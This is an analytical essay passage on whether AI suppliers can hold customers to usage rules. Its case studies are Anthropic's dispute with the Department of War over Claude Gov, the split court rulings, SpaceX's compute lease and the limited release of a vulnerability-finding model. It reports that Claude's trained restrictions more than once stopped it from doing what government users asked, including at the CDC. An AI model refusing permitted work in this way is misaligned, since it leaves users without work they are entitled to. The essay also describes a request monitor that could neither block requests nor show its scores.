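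Physical complements are another limit. Landsat images were useful because companies could follow them up by drilling, and they would still have to drill if AI read the images better. Owners kept old factories because buildings are expensive and last a long time. Better plans for a new factory don't make the old one wear out sooner, although a large enough gain can make it worth scrapping early. In the earlier example, the owner rebuilds if the new factory's running costs fall from 80 to below 70, because its total yearly cost, including construction, is then less than the 100 it costs to run the old one.

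The older cases are therefore a poor guide where the main thing missing is planning, teaching or writing software, but they are likely to be a better one where it is a building, a road or an agreement between people with different interests. Peru's schools fall in between. A good AI tutor might make up for lessons that teachers never designed, but it would still need electricity, an internet connection and a child who wants to use it. A new lottery could test this by giving some schools laptops with a tutor and others the same laptops without one. If pupils with the tutor did much better while their teachers went on teaching as before, the technology would have supplied part of what it needs to be useful.

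## Can a supplier hold its customers to permitted uses?

AI suppliers set rules for their customers, whereas nobody told American factory owners what they could do with electric motors, or gold companies what they could do with satellite images. On the third view, these rules determine what people do with a model. The hardest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic insisted on two restrictions on the use of Claude, and the department would accept no limit except the law.

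### Two restrictions and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026 Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself would choose a target and launch the strike.

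These limits didn't seem to worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

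Anthropic objected to surveillance and weapons uses for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law didn't address. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. A more reliable model might remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed.

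On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

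### What Anthropic could enforce

To enforce a rule, a supplier has to detect the forbidden use and refuse it. On its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. But with Claude Gov, it couldn't read the department's requests, or alter or shut down a model once the department was using it. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the usage policy a purely contractual limit.

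The department still spent months trying to remove the two restrictions, which suggests that it took the contract seriously. It would have had less reason to negotiate if it had planned to break them in secret.

It also worried about refusals built into the model, which work even when the supplier can't see a request. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority stressed that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One instance involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix that problem, and the California court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

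Anthropic trains Claude to refuse a fixed list of tasks, and also trains it on a written "constitution" of general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. A model trained this way may refuse in a situation that the contract doesn't cover and its developer didn't foresee. Training can therefore give the supplier something close to residual control, because it affects what happens in cases the contract leaves open.

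The department can test for this. It and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and a deployed model doesn't change on its own. Tests should catch refusals in routine work, but they can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

One real operation added to the distrust. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press articles that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The department said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. The department also said that Anthropic's leaders had told it in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to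 a restriction.

### The ban

Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei, and wrote on 4 March that the two sides were "very close".

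Other agencies had already begun to cut Anthropic off. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the laws requires all challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued an injunction on 26 March blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. The administration then allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's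 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the judges weighed Anthropic's financial losses against the risk of interfering with military procurement during a conflict.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on almost all its claims, deciding them without a trial. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

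| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the system | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Does a good motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
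| Result | Anthropic won | The department won |

Lin found that the first law concerns covert acts by hostile parties. Anthropic had stated its position openly for months and had offered to help the department move to another supplier, so she saw no reason to suspect sabotage.

Much of the D.C. case depended on what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the word must mean something malicious, because it follows "sabotage" in the law. The majority gave it a neutral meaning, roughly to arrange, operate or control, according to the court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", but held that its reasons didn't matter.

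Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, Courthouse News reported. In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different dangers.

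The majority's definition seems very broad. Developers of frontier models commonly train them to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and under this definition every developer that does so is manipulating its product. The law still requires the Secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These two requirements are now the main limits on the law's use, and they depend heavily on the Secretary's judgement.

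The difference between the laws can't explain the whole disagreement, because both courts also applied the same Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The department had accepted the restrictions for about two years, and its risk assessment cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice before the measures took effect, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

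This may be partly because Lin was also judging much wider measures, including Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised that ban. A judge could consistently see the wider measures as punishment and the narrower exclusion as a reasonable precaution. But the two courts did read the department's motives differently.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also stressed different facts about the technology. The department first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation. It later abandoned the claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Lin thought this removed most of the case for a security risk. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and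 could supply updated versions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

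The D.C. designation remains in force for now, so contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the wider measures.

### A maker's responsibility and a government's orders

Anthropic argues that a model's developer knows best how the model fails. A manufacturer that believes its product will kill the wrong people has a good reason not to sell it for that purpose, even if the sale is legal. Anthropic also wasn't trying to stop the department from buying from someone else.

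The government argues that elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them should decide how the military fights. A unit under attack can't call a supplier to ask for an exception. The supplier might also add restrictions later. At the May hearing, described in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military that builds Claude into its planning systems could then depend on a company that keeps adding conditions.

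Katsas added at the same hearing that the model is unpredictable. This is true of every frontier model, and it supports both the department's argument against depending on Claude and Anthropic's argument against letting Claude fire weapons. Dropping the restriction from the contract wouldn't have made the model more predictable.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds when the law is out of date. If no statute covers a new kind of surveillance, a contract with that phrase permits it. The government can reasonably reply that Congress, not a software company, should fill such gaps. But Congress may take years, and until then the department's own lawyers would largely decide what counts as lawful.

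Both arguments are reasonable, and neither requires one side to control the other. If the parties can't agree, the department can buy a different model, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so. The department's case is harder to accept when it tries to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic. The D.C. designation falls between these two actions. It is hard for the department to keep Claude out of its own systems without some control over contractors, because a contractor may build Claude into something it sells to the department.

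### What the restrictions achieved

Anthropic kept both restrictions, but it was much less able to prevent the prohibited uses than to refuse permission for them. It couldn't see how the department used Claude, so it can't be sure that nobody broke the restrictions.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In January Hegseth had ordered that any department contract for AI services permit "any lawful use", so suppliers that signed later presumably had to accept that term. OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei called the layer "safety theater", but he runs a rival company that was then in dispute with the department.

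A safety layer could still prevent the department from doing something its contract allows, if it makes a model decline certain requests. In that case, Katsas's argument about training would also apply to OpenAI. The wording of a contract therefore does not fully show what a supplier has agreed to.

One supplier's restrictions had limited effect because the department had other suppliers. If every leading developer had kept the same two restrictions, the department would have had to use a weaker model, build its own or force a developer to cooperate. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, and their employers did not commit to the same limits.

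Claude was hard to replace immediately, though. The department gave itself about six months to replace it, and Hegseth would hardly have raised the Defense Production Act if an equally good model had been ready. Anthropic may have had considerable bargaining power during those six months and much less afterwards.

The department had power because it could make refusal so expensive. An ordinary customer can take away only its own business, which here was worth at most about $100 million a year under the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, refusing could have cost 20 times as much as losing that agreement. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, but most of the threat plausibly came from the effect on other customers.

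Suppose a supplier would give up business worth 300 to keep a restriction. It will refuse a customer whose business is worth 100, but if that customer can also drive away other business worth 1,900, refusing would cost 2,000 and the supplier will give in. Anthropic held out, perhaps because it valued the restrictions very highly or expected the courts to block the widest measures. A smaller company that sells mostly to defence contractors might have gone out of business before a court ruled.

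How well a supplier can hold a government to its rules therefore depends partly on the law. Lin's ruling lets a supplier refuse with less risk, because it removes the penalties on unrelated business. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling the risk is greater, since a supplier that refuses one term can lose both its own contracts and its sales through every contractor that works for the department.

### SpaceX's power over Anthropic

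Anthropic is also a customer. It rents its Colossus capacity from SpaceX, which has a rival model. According to SpaceX's filing, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Elon Musk has also claimed the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

The filing describes terms that both companies agreed to, but Musk's statement alone can't add to them. Unless the agreements contain a clause like the one he described, SpaceX would have to give notice and let Anthropic use the chips for another three months, which would be far too slow in an emergency.

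For most other purposes, the notice clause gives SpaceX more power than Musk claimed. It doesn't appear to require a reason, so SpaceX could end the lease to use the chips for Grok, or because it disliked something Anthropic had published. It wouldn't have to show that anyone had been harmed, or convince a court that the harm was to "humanity".

SpaceX would find it hard to use this power to enforce a detailed rule, because it can't normally see the output of Anthropic's models. It would probably learn of a harmful use from the news. The lease is better suited to enforcing broad demands that SpaceX can check from outside, such as that Anthropic not release a particular model.

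Ending the lease would hurt both sides. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent unless it found another tenant or a good use for the chips. Anthropic would have 90 days to replace more than 220,000 chips, half the time the department gave itself to replace Claude. While compute is scarce, the threat of ending the lease is serious, and SpaceX might win concessions without giving notice. A developer that rents from several companies is less vulnerable to any one of them.

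### Choosing the customers

A supplier that can't watch its customers closely can be careful about whom it accepts. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. On 7 April, it announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI has also limited access to the cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model.

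Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before making Mythos available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began deploying it in April. The NSA is part of the Department of War, which had just declared Anthropic a security risk. Lin saw this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage.

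A customer is more willing to deal with a supplier it distrusts when it has no equal substitute. The department could replace Claude for general work, but apparently nobody else was offering a model as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The comparison is imperfect, because defensive security work didn't require Anthropic to give up either restriction, so the two sides had much less to argue about.

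A supplier that chooses its customers has less need to monitor every request. A bank that wants to protect its own systems has little reason to attack someone else's, so the supplier can tolerate gaps in its monitoring. But an employee of the bank might misuse its access, and the supplier will turn away some people who would have used the model well. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have a better claim to Mythos than a large company, but find it harder to pass the vetting.

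Governments can also overrule the supplier's choice. The Commerce Department's order to cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models excluded foreign programmers as well as foreign attackers. Some of those programmers presumably maintain software that Americans rely on.

A limited release is meant to give defenders a head start. Mythos found its first ten thousand serious flaws faster than people could fix them, so access was enough to find flaws. But it made people safer only if the flaws were repaired, which takes programmers who know the code, tests to check that a fix doesn't break something else, and users who install the update.

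Maintainers need to make repairs before the head start ends. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking, attackers will be able to download a model as good as Mythos within that time. Fixing 10,000 flaws would mean about 575 repairs a week over four months, or about 330 a week over seven. These figures are rough because some flaws matter far more than others and attackers won't find all of them.

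If maintainers can fix only 200 flaws a week, they will have fixed about 3,500 after four months, however many more the model finds. Giving Mythos to another hundred organisations would then mostly lengthen the list of unfixed flaws. Paying maintainers, or using the model to write and test the fixes, would help more. A longer list has some value if somebody can tell which flaws are the worst, because maintainers can then fix those first.

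A limited release can also do harm. Attackers could use any flaw on the list that hasn't been fixed, and more people know about each flaw than before. A published fix can also point attackers to the flaw, which puts users who are slow to update at risk. The best measure of such a programme is therefore the share of serious flaws that maintainers have fixed, and users have patched, by the time anyone can get an equally capable model.
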